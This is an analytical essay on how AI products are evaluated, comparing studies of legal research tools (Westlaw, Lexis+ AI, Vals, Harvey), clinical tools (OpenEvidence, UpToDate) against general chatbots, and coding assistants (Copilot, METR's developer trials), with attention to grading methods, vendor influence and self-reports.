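LexisNexis also disputed the hallucination rate reported for its tool. Jeffrey Pfeifer, its chief product officer, told LawSites that the company's own analysis showed far fewer hallucinations, that the researchers had defined hallucination more broadly, and that an upgrade in late April had addressed many of the problems.

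Mike Dahn, who runs product management for Westlaw, gave a more detailed reply for Thomson Reuters. The company had tested the tool on hundreds of real research questions and found it about 90% accurate. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the tool did worse in the study because the questions included types that customers rarely or never ask.

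Thomson Reuters is better placed than any outsider to know what its customers ask, and its grading procedure sounds careful. But Dahn's post gives neither the questions nor a definition of accuracy, and the definition could matter as much as the questions. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as accurate only if it was both correct and properly cited, which gave Westlaw 42%. If Thomson Reuters counted every answer without a hallucination as accurate, the comparable figure is 67%. That difference in definition would account for 25 of the 48 points between the two results, and the choice of questions would have to account for the other 23.

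The false-premise queries probably don't account for those 23 points, because the tools were most accurate on them and removing them would have made the results worse. Hallucination rates were only slightly higher for queries that depended on place or date than for general research. Still, nobody outside the companies knows how many customers' questions are simpler than all of the ones tested. Magesh and colleagues say they chose difficult queries on purpose and did not try to estimate the hallucination rate in everyday use. Hard questions are a fair test of a promise that a tool never makes things up, but a law firm deciding how much checking to budget for would need to test a sample of its own questions.

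The rates are also out of date. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study covers neither the assistant that LexisNexis released in January 2025 nor the CoCounsel that Westlaw released that August. Newer models do not necessarily make fewer errors, though. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024.

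### The Vals reports and vendor consent

Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems, published its first legal report in February 2025. It tested products only with the vendor's approval and only on tasks that the vendor had chosen from a list of seven. This avoided the problem of testing the wrong product. Law firms supplied the questions, and independent lawyers also answered them, without knowing that they were taking part in a study.

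AI did best at answering questions about documents. An assistant from the startup Harvey scored 94.8% and CoCounsel 89.6%, against 70.1% for the lawyers. The lawyers did better at marking up changes to contracts, scoring 79.7% against Harvey's 65.0%. An LLM graded the answers by checking them against lists of points they should contain. Long answers have more chances to include those points, but in the Stanford study they had more chances to contain an error. The same AI product could therefore score well in one test and badly in the other because it writes long answers.

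Vendors could also withdraw before publication. LexisNexis did so after Vals had written the report, and Harvey and vLex each withdrew from one task. In Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025), LexisNexis said a major upgrade had made the analysis out of date. That may be true, but a vendor with a poor score could give the same reason. As with the private tests on Chatbot Arena, readers see only the scores that vendors were willing to publish, so the published average probably overstates how well the market as a whole performs.

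Vals postponed legal research to a separate report, *VLAIR* (2025), published in October. It covered three smaller legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT, but not Westlaw or Lexis+ AI. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one big vendor took part and then kept its results private. Vals also disclosed that at least one participant was its customer. The report is therefore only partly independent. Its grading was stronger than in February, with at least two lawyers or law librarians grading every answer blind.

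On 200 questions from law firms, the four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. With so few questions, the ranking of the four products is unreliable. Surprisingly, ChatGPT, which could search the web, matched the legal products' 80% accuracy but scored six points lower on the quality of its sources. The lawyers did better on four of the ten question types, and Vals thinks they may have lost points on the others because their short answers left out parts of the model answer. Each question was a single prompt with no follow-up, which is not how most people do research.

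### Surveys of fifty states' laws

Outside researchers have since tested Westlaw and LexisNexis again, without relying on the vendors to volunteer. Both companies advertise tools that compare the law across all fifty states. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested these tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance, using tables compiled by US Department of Labor lawyers as the answer key. Westlaw's tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI got 64%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

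Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws in the key, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI gave far fewer false positives but found only 29% of the laws. For a lawyer who needs a complete list, missing that many laws is probably worse than getting false positives, because the lawyer can check a false "yes".

The comparison has weaknesses that all favour a third tool, STARA, which some of the same researchers had built. STARA first scored 83%. The team then found that many of its apparent errors were real laws that the government's lawyers had missed, and correcting the answer key raised its score to 92%. The team did not make the same corrections for the commercial tools. Westlaw's tool, which answers yes even more often than STARA, might also have gained several points. It also accepts only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to leave out most of the context they gave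 the other tools. This is partly a weakness of the test, but Westlaw's customers face the same character limit.

### Trials with law students

None of these tests shows whether a lawyer with the tool does better work than a lawyer without it. Randomized trials have begun to address that, so far with law students. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned students to use GPT-4 for some legal tasks and graded the results blind. The students worked much faster with it, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently.

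*AI-Powered Lawyering* reports a later trial that included a commercial legal product. The trial recruited 127 students at the universities of Michigan and Minnesota for six tasks, such as writing a client email, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). Each student did two randomly assigned tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, a retrieval-based tool from vLex.

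This time, both tools improved the quality of the work. AI also produced statistically significant productivity gains on five of the six tasks. Those gains ranged from about 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and from 34% to 140% with o1-preview. Work done with o1-preview contained some hallucinations, while work done with Vincent AI contained about as many as work done without AI.

That last result does not contradict the Stanford study. Magesh and colleagues graded the tool's output, while the trial graded work that students had a chance to correct before submitting. The products also differed. With only about 254 pieces of work per condition, the trial could easily have missed a modest increase in hallucinations if they were rare in every condition.

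The vendor, vLex, has since overstated the finding. On its *Vincent AI* page, it advertises a productivity boost of "a minimum of 38%" across legal workflows, but 38% was the smallest significant gain in the trial, and the sixth task showed no significant gain.

Students may also check AI output more or less carefully than lawyers with paying clients do. In another trial, students who used AI early in a piece of work did better later on, even after they lost access to it. This is some evidence against the fear that the tools simply replace thinking. Daniel Schwarcz, who co-authored the trial, discusses it in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, but he also discusses risks in using AI to revise legal analysis.

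### Errors that reach the courts

Some lawyers do not check. In April 2026, in *U.S. v. Farris*, a federal appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in briefs that a lawyer's staff had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. LLRX quotes the court's remark that the briefs "cited real legal authorities" and that this did not excuse the lawyer. In October another federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them, according to *Commit or Abstain?*

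The same paper cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. When the count was just over 400, Afane and colleagues attributed most of the reported incidents to consumer chatbots rather than legal research products. The tracker can't provide an error rate for either type of tool, because nobody counts the filings that lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly, or the errors that no judge or opponent noticed.

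## Comparing OpenEvidence and UpToDate with general chatbots

Doctors have research tools much like the ones sold to lawyers. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI use retrieval-augmented generation to answer clinical questions from medical sources. OpenEvidence is free for verified US clinicians and carries advertising. Its partners include the *New England Journal of Medicine* and Cochrane, according to *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual* by Nobes, Sanders and colleagues. UpToDate Expert AI is an addition to UpToDate, a long-established medical reference, and costs individual subscribers about $699 a year.

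Both vendors promise better clinical answers than a general chatbot. OpenEvidence says that about 40% of US physicians use it (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). In the summer of 2025, it announced that its AI was the first to score 100% on the US medical licensing exam (Kucharski, *Benchmark bickering*).

OpenEvidence seems to cite real papers. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) checked all 4,979 references that the tool gave in reply to 150 standard prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. The study did not check whether the references supported the answers, and the legal tools often cited sources that did not support theirs.

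### The NYU Langone study

Researchers at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, tested whether OpenEvidence and UpToDate beat general models. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), the first version of their paper, was posted in December 2025 and used only public benchmarks. *Nature Medicine* published a much-changed version on 12 June 2026, along with a *Peer Review File* containing the reviewers' criticisms and the researchers' answers.

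The published study has three stages. The first uses 500 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The second uses 500 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, which comes with physician-written criteria for a good answer. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did better than the two clinical tools on both benchmarks, and GPT-5.2 had the highest HealthBench score.

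For the third stage, the team took 100 anonymised queries that clinicians had typed into the hospital's own secure version of GPT during routine care. It added a sixth system, the AI Overview that appears above Google's search results, and had three physicians grade each answer:

100 queries × 6 systems = 600 answers

600 answers × 3 graders = 1,800 ratings

Twelve US physicians did the blinded grading, giving about 150 ratings each. Each rating included four scores from 1 to 4, for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, and two yes-or-no flags for harmful content and hallucination. The 1,800 ratings cover only 100 questions, so they provide much less information than ratings of 1,800 different questions would.

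| System | Average score (1 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All the statistically significant differences were between the top three systems and the bottom three. OpenEvidence and UpToDate, which are marketed for clinical decisions, therefore did about as well as a free search feature.

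### How large the gaps are

Claude scored 0.28 points higher than OpenEvidence. That gap would arise if OpenEvidence scored one point lower on 28 of every 100 scores and the same on the rest. The researchers count a 3 or a 4 as acceptable, and every system averaged above 3. A doctor might notice no difference on most questions.

OpenEvidence lost many points on clarity, where it averaged 2.84. If the overall score is a simple average of the four measures, it averaged about 3.37 on the other three. Raising its clarity to that level would add 0.13 to its overall score, closing nearly half of its gap with Claude. The researchers concluded that its weakness was "communication, not knowledge".

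The graders' comments only partly support that. At a reviewer's request, the team sorted the comments on low-scoring answers by type of error. OpenEvidence had 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganised answers, but it also had 12 of the 33 about missing safety information, a more serious fault, compared with two to four for each general model. These counts are rough because comments were optional and the team devised the categories afterwards.

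UpToDate's low average may have a different cause. It refused to answer 19% of the queries, while the three general models refused between 1% and 3%. The team left refusals out when it sorted the comments on low scores, which suggests that the graders did score them. If every refusal got a 1, UpToDate's average on the questions it answered would be:

(3.17 − 0.19 × 1) ÷ 0.81 = 3.68

That would put it about level with Gemini. If refusals averaged 2, the figure would be 3.44, still well above 3.17. The comments fit this explanation, since UpToDate's answers drew 20 complaints, compared with 21 for GPT-5.2 and 19 for Claude. A doctor who gets a refusal loses time but at least knows to look elsewhere.

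The physicians agreed much more about how the systems ranked than about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa, was only 0.10 to 0.20 for individual scores. The researchers point out that 89% to 95% of paired scores were within one point of each other, but that is easy to achieve when most scores are 3 or 4. Stronger evidence of agreement is that all 12 physicians, taken separately, ranked the general models above the clinical tools. A shared taste for fluent prose would explain this better than chance. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, who was not involved, told Spichak that such grading would favour general models because they are more conversational.

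No system produced significantly more harmful content or hallucinations than the others. But the study used 100 questions, so it could easily have missed a difference between a tool that gives dangerous advice 1% of the time and one that gives it 4% of the time.

### What changed during peer review

The original study did not include the physicians. In the first submission, an LLM graded the HealthBench answers, and one reviewer thought the flaws were too serious to fix with incremental revision.

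One objection was benchmark contamination. MedQA and HealthBench are public, so an LLM may have seen the questions and answers in its training text, and a high score would then partly measure memory. The other reviewer thought this very likely and added that it favours general models, because their developers release new versions more often and each version is another chance for the benchmark to enter the training text. The clinical tools also contain LLMs that may have seen MedQA, so nobody can say how much of the gap comes from contamination. The researchers added the 100 hospital queries, which had never been public, largely to answer this objection.

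A further problem with the HealthBench stage was that OpenAI built the benchmark, one OpenAI model (GPT-4.1) graded the answers, and another (GPT-5) scored highest. The team replaced the single grader with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. This helps with favouritism towards OpenAI, since Google's and Anthropic's models can outvote OpenAI's. It does less to protect the clinical tools from bias, because all three judges were also among the models being tested. The researchers conceded the point and now call the physicians' grading their primary evidence and HealthBench supplementary.

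The team also sent questions to the general models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program query another, but typed them by hand into the clinical tools' websites. A website may add hidden instructions or cut answers short. The researchers replied that the clinical tools had no public API. The reviewer also suggested matching the length and format of the answers, but the researchers declined because layout is part of what a doctor gets from the product. That is reasonable for a test of deployed tools, but a grader who used OpenEvidence at work might have recognised its style despite the blinding.

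The models also changed between versions. The first version tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the revision, the team ran newer general models in February 2026, but for the two public benchmarks it kept some clinical-tool answers collected between September and November 2025. The general models' answers were therefore collected up to five months later on those benchmarks. The newer models can't have caused the general models' win, since the older ones had already won, but they probably widened the gap. For the hospital queries, the team ran all the systems in February.

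One reviewer also asked the researchers to discuss NOHARM, a benchmark for the safety of medical advice. The reviewer said a specialised medical model very narrowly beat the best general model on NOHARM. The researchers added a sentence saying that tests of knowledge and communication may not fully capture clinical risk.

### The vendors' replies

OpenEvidence publicly attacked the study and sent *Nature Medicine* a letter demanding a retraction and an apology. In a LinkedIn post that Kucharski quotes, it made the contamination argument and objected that HealthBench rewards arbitrary style choices, giving an example in which its tool scored 20% worse for leaving out a particular email header. It also pointed out that the researchers had added the hospital queries only after reviewers objected to the rest.

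All of these points are at least partly right, but none undermines the physicians' scores. Researchers are supposed to add better evidence when peer reviewers criticize their work. OpenEvidence also advertised a perfect exam score, which weakens its case for dismissing exam questions. Kucharski asks whether the company would have called the exam unrepresentative if its tool had done badly.

OpenEvidence also accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest. According to Spichak, the company said that they had asked for API access to power a competing in-house product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, replied that the team stood by the study and had disclosed relevant interests under the journal's and institution's rules. He declined to comment further. If the company's account is accurate, a grudge could have influenced the choice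 of questions and comparators. The physicians didn't know which system they were grading, so a grudge could not have changed their scores unless they recognised the system's style.

UpToDate responded more mildly, complaining that the sample was small, that others could not reproduce it, and that the study lacked a rigorous clinical reference standard. The complaint about reproducibility is fair, because the researchers released the grading criteria and some sample questions but not the full set of 100.

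The dispute has continued in *Nature Medicine*, where Beaulieu-Jones and Nemati argue in the title of their critique that limited benchmarks constrain the NYU study's conclusions. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cited the study in November without mentioning a correction or retraction.

### A second study with the opposite result

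OpenEvidence began emailing physicians for another comparison on 16 June, four days after the NYU study came out, and this time its product won. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,156 comparisons of answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The systems answered 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence in a single week. In each comparison, a physician in the relevant specialty saw two answers side by side, in identical formatting and without the systems' names, and chose the better one on five measures.

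The primary outcome was the win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) ÷ comparisons

A system scores 100% if graders always prefer it and zero if it wins and loses equally often. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored 24.7% (confidence interval 18.4% to 30.8%), Claude −1.5%, Gemini −2.1% and GPT-5.5 −21.1%. OpenEvidence also led on clinical usefulness, source quality, completeness and ease of checking.

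The typical gap was modest, as in the NYU study. Graders comparing the accuracy of OpenEvidence and GPT-5.5 preferred OpenEvidence 45.0% of the time and GPT-5.5 14.7% of the time, and judged the two about equal in the remaining 40%. If only "much better" ratings count as wins, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy falls from 24.7% to 9.6%.

OpenEvidence helped plan the study's data collection, supplied the questions, recruited and paid the physicians, and ran the survey. None of the researchers is affiliated with the company, and Jean Feng of the University of California, San Francisco, ran a preplanned analysis without knowing which system was which. The team has also published all the questions, answers and ratings, which NYU did not do. The analysis therefore looks more independent than the data collection.

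Recruitment is a concern because only 149 of the 12,000 physicians OpenEvidence emailed (1.2%) finished the survey, and about half of the graders had OpenEvidence accounts. Account holders may have liked a familiar style. But physicians without accounts also preferred OpenEvidence's answers on accuracy, by 22.6% compared with 33.8% among account holders, so familiarity can't explain the whole lead.

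It is less clear what the graders were measuring. Physicians took a median of 127 seconds to read two answers and make five judgements. Few can have looked anything up, so "more accurate" probably means that an answer seemed right to a specialist. In the main analysis, OpenEvidence had its biggest lead, 38.8%, on source quality, which the graders rated without seeing the citations. They may have relied on guidelines named in the answers, or a good overall impression may have raised every score.

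Answer length also mattered. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and its accuracy score was about even when its answer was longer. Its last place may therefore reflect the brevity of its answers more than their medical quality. OpenEvidence led whether its answer was longer or shorter, but its lead was twice as large when its answer was longer.

### Whether the source of the questions explains the disagreement

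The NYU queries came from clinicians who had chosen to ask a general chatbot, and Feng and colleagues' queries came from physicians who had chosen OpenEvidence. Each set could favour the kind of system its users had picked. Adam Rodman, a physician and AI researcher who uses both, told Spichak that he looks up a drug dose in OpenEvidence but takes a tricky case to a general model. If many doctors do the same, each sample will contain many of the questions its product handles best.

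Feng and colleagues partly tested this by having physicians compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions, which did not come from OpenEvidence's users. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy shrank to 14.1%, and its leads on the other four measures also shrank, as one would expect if its own users' questions had given it an advantage. The confidence interval for the accuracy lead is wide (3.3% to 25.3%), so the drop could be chance. But OpenEvidence still came first, so the source of the questions does not fully explain its win.

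The two studies got opposite results on HealthBench. General models beat OpenEvidence in the NYU study but lost to it when Feng and colleagues' physicians did the grading. The studies used different samples from the same collection, so a difference between user groups can't explain the results. The grading is a more likely explanation. At NYU, LLMs checked each answer against a list of criteria, some of which OpenEvidence calls arbitrary, while Feng and colleagues' specialists picked the answer they preferred. OpenEvidence may also have improved, since the answers in the two studies are up to nine months apart.

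Physicians graded the answers to the 100 hospital queries and OpenEvidence still lost, so the source of the questions could matter more there. Differences in grading methods and model versions could also matter. The NYU graders scored each answer separately and, as far as Feng and colleagues could tell, were not matched to questions in their own specialty. iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models* points out that the studies tested different versions of GPT and Claude.

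The method of access may explain part of OpenEvidence's poor clarity score at NYU. Feng and colleagues used an API for OpenEvidence because copying answers from the website can garble the formatting or cut off text. The NYU team had to use the website and described its lack of API access as a structural limit, but that access was at least partly up to the vendor.

A proper test would grade answers to both sets of questions by both methods, using the same versions of every system. Nobody outside NYU can do that while its questions remain private, but a third team could use the NYU method on Feng and colleagues' public questions. If OpenEvidence lost, the grading or the graders would be the likely cause of the studies' different results. If it won, the choice of questions and any improvement in the product would look more important.

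### LLMs as graders

Feng and colleagues also had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude judge the same pairs of answers. The LLM judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about the order of the rest. The four systems form six pairs, and random guessing would match the physicians' order on three of them on average. Averaged over the five measures, Gemini matched the physicians on about 4.4 pairs, Claude on 3.8 and GPT-5.5 on 2.4. GPT-5.5 favored its own answers especially strongly.

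Combining the three judges into a panel did not help. The panel matched the physicians on about 2.8 pairs, slightly worse than chance. This is relevant to the NYU study, which adopted a panel of LLMs to fix its grading problem. However, the judges did not reliably favour general models over OpenEvidence, so judge bias alone probably does not explain OpenEvidence's loss on HealthBench. The written criteria may have mattered more.

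LLMs seem to grade better when the criteria are narrow. Zhao and colleagues asked physicians to break down a good answer into separate points, such as calculating a particular liver score, and had an LLM check whether answers included each point. The LLM agreed with the majority of three physicians on 94.5% of 1,296 judgements. Individual physicians did about as well, agreeing with a reference based on their colleagues 92.3% of the time. A checklist makes grading more consistent, but an answer can still lose points for omitting something the reader did not need, or gain points for being longer. When Zhao and colleagues asked two models for more detailed answers, scores rose by about 0.06 on a 0-to-1 scale for every extra 1,000 characters.

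Their benchmark, published in November 2026, is the newest comparison to include OpenEvidence. Physicians at Chinese hospitals wrote its 1,536 questions in Chinese, rather than taking them from users of OpenEvidence or a general chatbot. OpenEvidence came second of ten systems overall, with a score of 0.449. Baichuan-M4, another medical model, came first with 0.563, and the general model Kimi-K3 was just behind OpenEvidence with 0.446. The benchmark also tested GPT-5.6, but not Claude or Gemini.

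All ten systems answered at least 97% of the multiple-choice questions about guidelines correctly, so exam-style questions could no longer distinguish between them. On the other tasks, OpenEvidence's rank depended on the type of question. It came seventh on short cases that stated the clinical question, but first on full laboratory reports, where the system had to identify the problem itself. It stayed first after an adjustment for length. The general models ran without a system for looking up documents, which may have helped OpenEvidence.

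## Randomizing coding tasks among experienced developers

The OpenEvidence studies graded the tool's answers, so they could not show whether doctors work any better with it. Researchers who study programmers have tried to measure the work itself. Vendors sell coding assistants largely by promising to save time, and version control software, which programmers use to store and share code, records what they submit and when.

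GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers keep their code, released an assistant called Copilot to the public in 2022. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) analyzes Copilot's economic effects. Its section "Generative AI redefines developer productivity" starts from an experiment in which programmers with Copilot finished a task 55.8% faster than those without it.

### Two studies of GitHub Copilot

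The 55.8% comes from Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. In May and June 2022 they hired 95 freelance programmers and randomly assigned 45 of them to use Copilot and 50 to work without it. Everyone wrote the same small JavaScript program, a toy web server that reads a request and returns the right response. The clock started when a programmer opened the assignment and stopped when the code first passed all twelve automatic tests. Among those who finished, 35 in each group, the average was 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without:

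(160.89 − 71.17) ÷ 160.89 = 55.8%

With only 70 finishers, the confidence interval is wide (21% to 89%). Still, because Copilot was assigned at random, this is good evidence that it sped up this task. It is much weaker evidence about programmers' everyday work. Participants did not have to fit their code into an existing codebase or satisfy a colleague. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 after two and a half hours, so speed mattered more than it usually does, and the researchers did not examine the quality of the code. This is also a vendor's study, since one of the four researchers worked for Microsoft and two for GitHub.

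In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) looked at ordinary work instead. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each randomly chose which of their developers would get Copilot first. Microsoft's experiment had 1,746 developers and ran from September 2022 to April 2023. Accenture's had 320 and ran for five months. The manufacturer's had 3,054, but some teams got access only six weeks before others. The main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review and add to the shared code.

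Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, 8.5% of the group offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and it took two reminder emails months later to raise the share to 42.5%. The researchers therefore estimated the effect on the people who took up the tool, which in its simplest form is:

effect on users = difference in output between the groups ÷ difference in the share using the tool

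If the group offered Copilot completed 10% more pull requests, and its share of users was 40 percentage points higher, the effect on users would be 10% ÷ 0.40 = 25%. Dividing by a small difference in shares magnifies the noise. Across the three companies, Copilot users completed 26.08% more pull requests, with a standard error of 10.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 6% to 46% even with thousands of developers. Less experienced developers gained more.

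Demirer told MIT Sloan that the companies designed and ran the experiments and that the researchers only analysed the data. Two of the six researchers work for Microsoft, and the team registered the study only after the experiments. Microsoft also ended its experiment early because developers in the control group had heard about AI assistants and wanted one. Two years later, developers' desire to use AI disrupted a trial run by outsiders much more seriously.

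### METR's trial of 246 tasks

METR is a nonprofit research institute that tests AI systems. It has some ties to AI companies, as it has contributed to the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about their models (Willison, 2025). But Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), who report its coding trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, all work for METR.

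The researchers wanted to avoid two weaknesses of the Copilot studies. Writing a basic web server is unlike most programming, and the code probably resembles a lot of the text that LLMs learn from, which favours the AI. The number of pull requests can also rise just because people split the same work into smaller pieces.

The trial recruited 16 developers who contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

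Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and broke up anything likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task. If AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Otherwise, they could use a search engine but no generative AI. They submitted the finished code for the project's usual review, made any changes the reviewer wanted, and reported the total time they had spent.

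Programmers differ greatly in speed. If METR had given AI to eight of the developers and withheld it from the other eight, two unusually quick people in one group could have determined the result. METR instead randomized the tasks, so every developer did some with AI and some without. A quick developer lowers the average time for both, so their speed largely cancels out of the comparison. With about 15 tasks per developer, the main thing left to chance is which tasks get AI.

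The forecasts correct for much of that. The main analysis fits this equation to the 246 tasks:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast without AI) + error

AI is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI use and 0 if not. The forecast is a proxy for task difficulty, so β measures the difference AI makes between tasks of similar difficulty. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1.

The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The raw averages differ by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. The 19% estimate corrects for this using the developers' forecasts of how long each task would take. This is fair because they made the forecasts before the tasks were randomly assigned, so the assignment could not have influenced them.

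Self-reported times could be wrong, so METR also had the developers record their screens. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on recording length and 24% based on self-reported times. The recordings also showed that developers used AI in 3 of the 54 recorded tasks where it was forbidden, and used no AI in about 16% of those where it was allowed. Both would make the measured effect slightly smaller than the effect of actually using AI.

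### What the developers believed

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the study, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, 39 percentage points away from the measured effect. The 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists asked to predict the result were further off than the developers had been, expecting cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

The trial is stronger evidence against these beliefs than for a slowdown, because a 20% cut lies far outside the confidence interval, while zero effect lies only just outside it.

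The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, and their forecasts of how long a task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they were wrong about the difference AI would make. Time saved is the difference between how long a task took with AI and how long it would have taken without it, and a developer who does the task once observes only one of those times. The developers also reported the task times METR used, but time actually spent on a task can be checked against a recording.

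Subtracting the usual exaggeration from self-reports would not make them reliable, because people can also underestimate a tool's effect. In the 2022 Copilot experiment, programmers who had used the tool guessed that it had raised their productivity by 35%, well below the measured gain. The control group, who had only watched a one-minute demonstration, gave the same average guess. People may largely be reporting what they expect of such a tool, whether or not they have used it.

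Self-reported speedups also don't measure how much AI raises the value of work. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, most of them recruited by email or through its staff's networks. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much it raised the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times. Both could be accurate, because people may use AI for tasks they would otherwise skip. A researcher might, for example, build a data dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but not have built it at all without AI. METR doubts even the lower figures. Its own staff, who know the results of the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Of the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions, METR could examine public work by two, and it concluded that both had overstated the gain.

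AI companies use surveys like this too. In its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) gave little weight to the company's survey on model use, partly because of this research on self-reports.

### Objections and METR's replies

Sixteen developers is a very small sample, but the number of tasks matters more for judging whether AI slowed these 16 people on these tasks. METR got similar intervals when it allowed for similarities among each developer's tasks. A method that also treats the developers as a sample from a larger population gave a somewhat wider interval. Since the original interval starts at only 2%, a slowdown among other developers is likely but not established. Becker and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their participants represent most programmers, and they estimate that AI sped up some of the 16.

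The developers also knew their projects unusually well, and METR mostly agrees that this left little for an assistant to add. AI slowed them more on familiar types of task than on less familiar ones. Some complained that the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they relied on, such as why an odd line of code had to stay for compatibility with old data. One who was using a feature for the first time said that AI had saved him three hours, though the trial gives reason to distrust such estimates. METR says the results are compatible with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code, so they don't contradict the Copilot experiment.

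Another objection is that the developers had too little practice with the tools. Nearly all had used chatbots, but only 44% had used Cursor before. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* pointed to the one participant with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who worked much faster with AI. After publication, a second participant told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and including him reduces the apparent gain among experienced users from about 25% to roughly zero. Within the first 50 hours, more practice made no clear difference, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI did not change the result much. Hundreds of hours of practice could still help, but two people are far too few to measure the benefit.

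METR examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, including several that would have meant it wasn't real. It found some evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other ten. One of the five was unreliable output: developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks checking and cleaning up what the AI had written. Another was the developers' optimism about AI, since people who think a tool is helping will keep using it when it isn't.

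It's less clear whether the developers did more work on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time, but that difference could be due to chance, and longer code is not necessarily better. Those who said AI had led them to expand their tasks had a smaller slowdown than the others. AI may also have helped in a way that task times don't show. Some developers found the work less tiring with it, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study ended.

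### The follow-up and the developers who refused

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. By then many developers had switched to agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can carry out a whole task with little supervision. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) and warned that they were unreliable.

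| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| 10 returning, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

If the estimates are taken at face value, the returning developers went from a slowdown to a speedup of about the same size, although the top row includes six people who did not return. Both later intervals include zero.

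METR was mainly worried that some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without.

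Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. On six of them AI saves 3 minutes, and on the other four it saves 30. Without AI the ten tasks take 600 minutes. With AI they take:

6 × 57 + 4 × 30 = 462 minutes

(600 − 462) ÷ 600 = 23% saved

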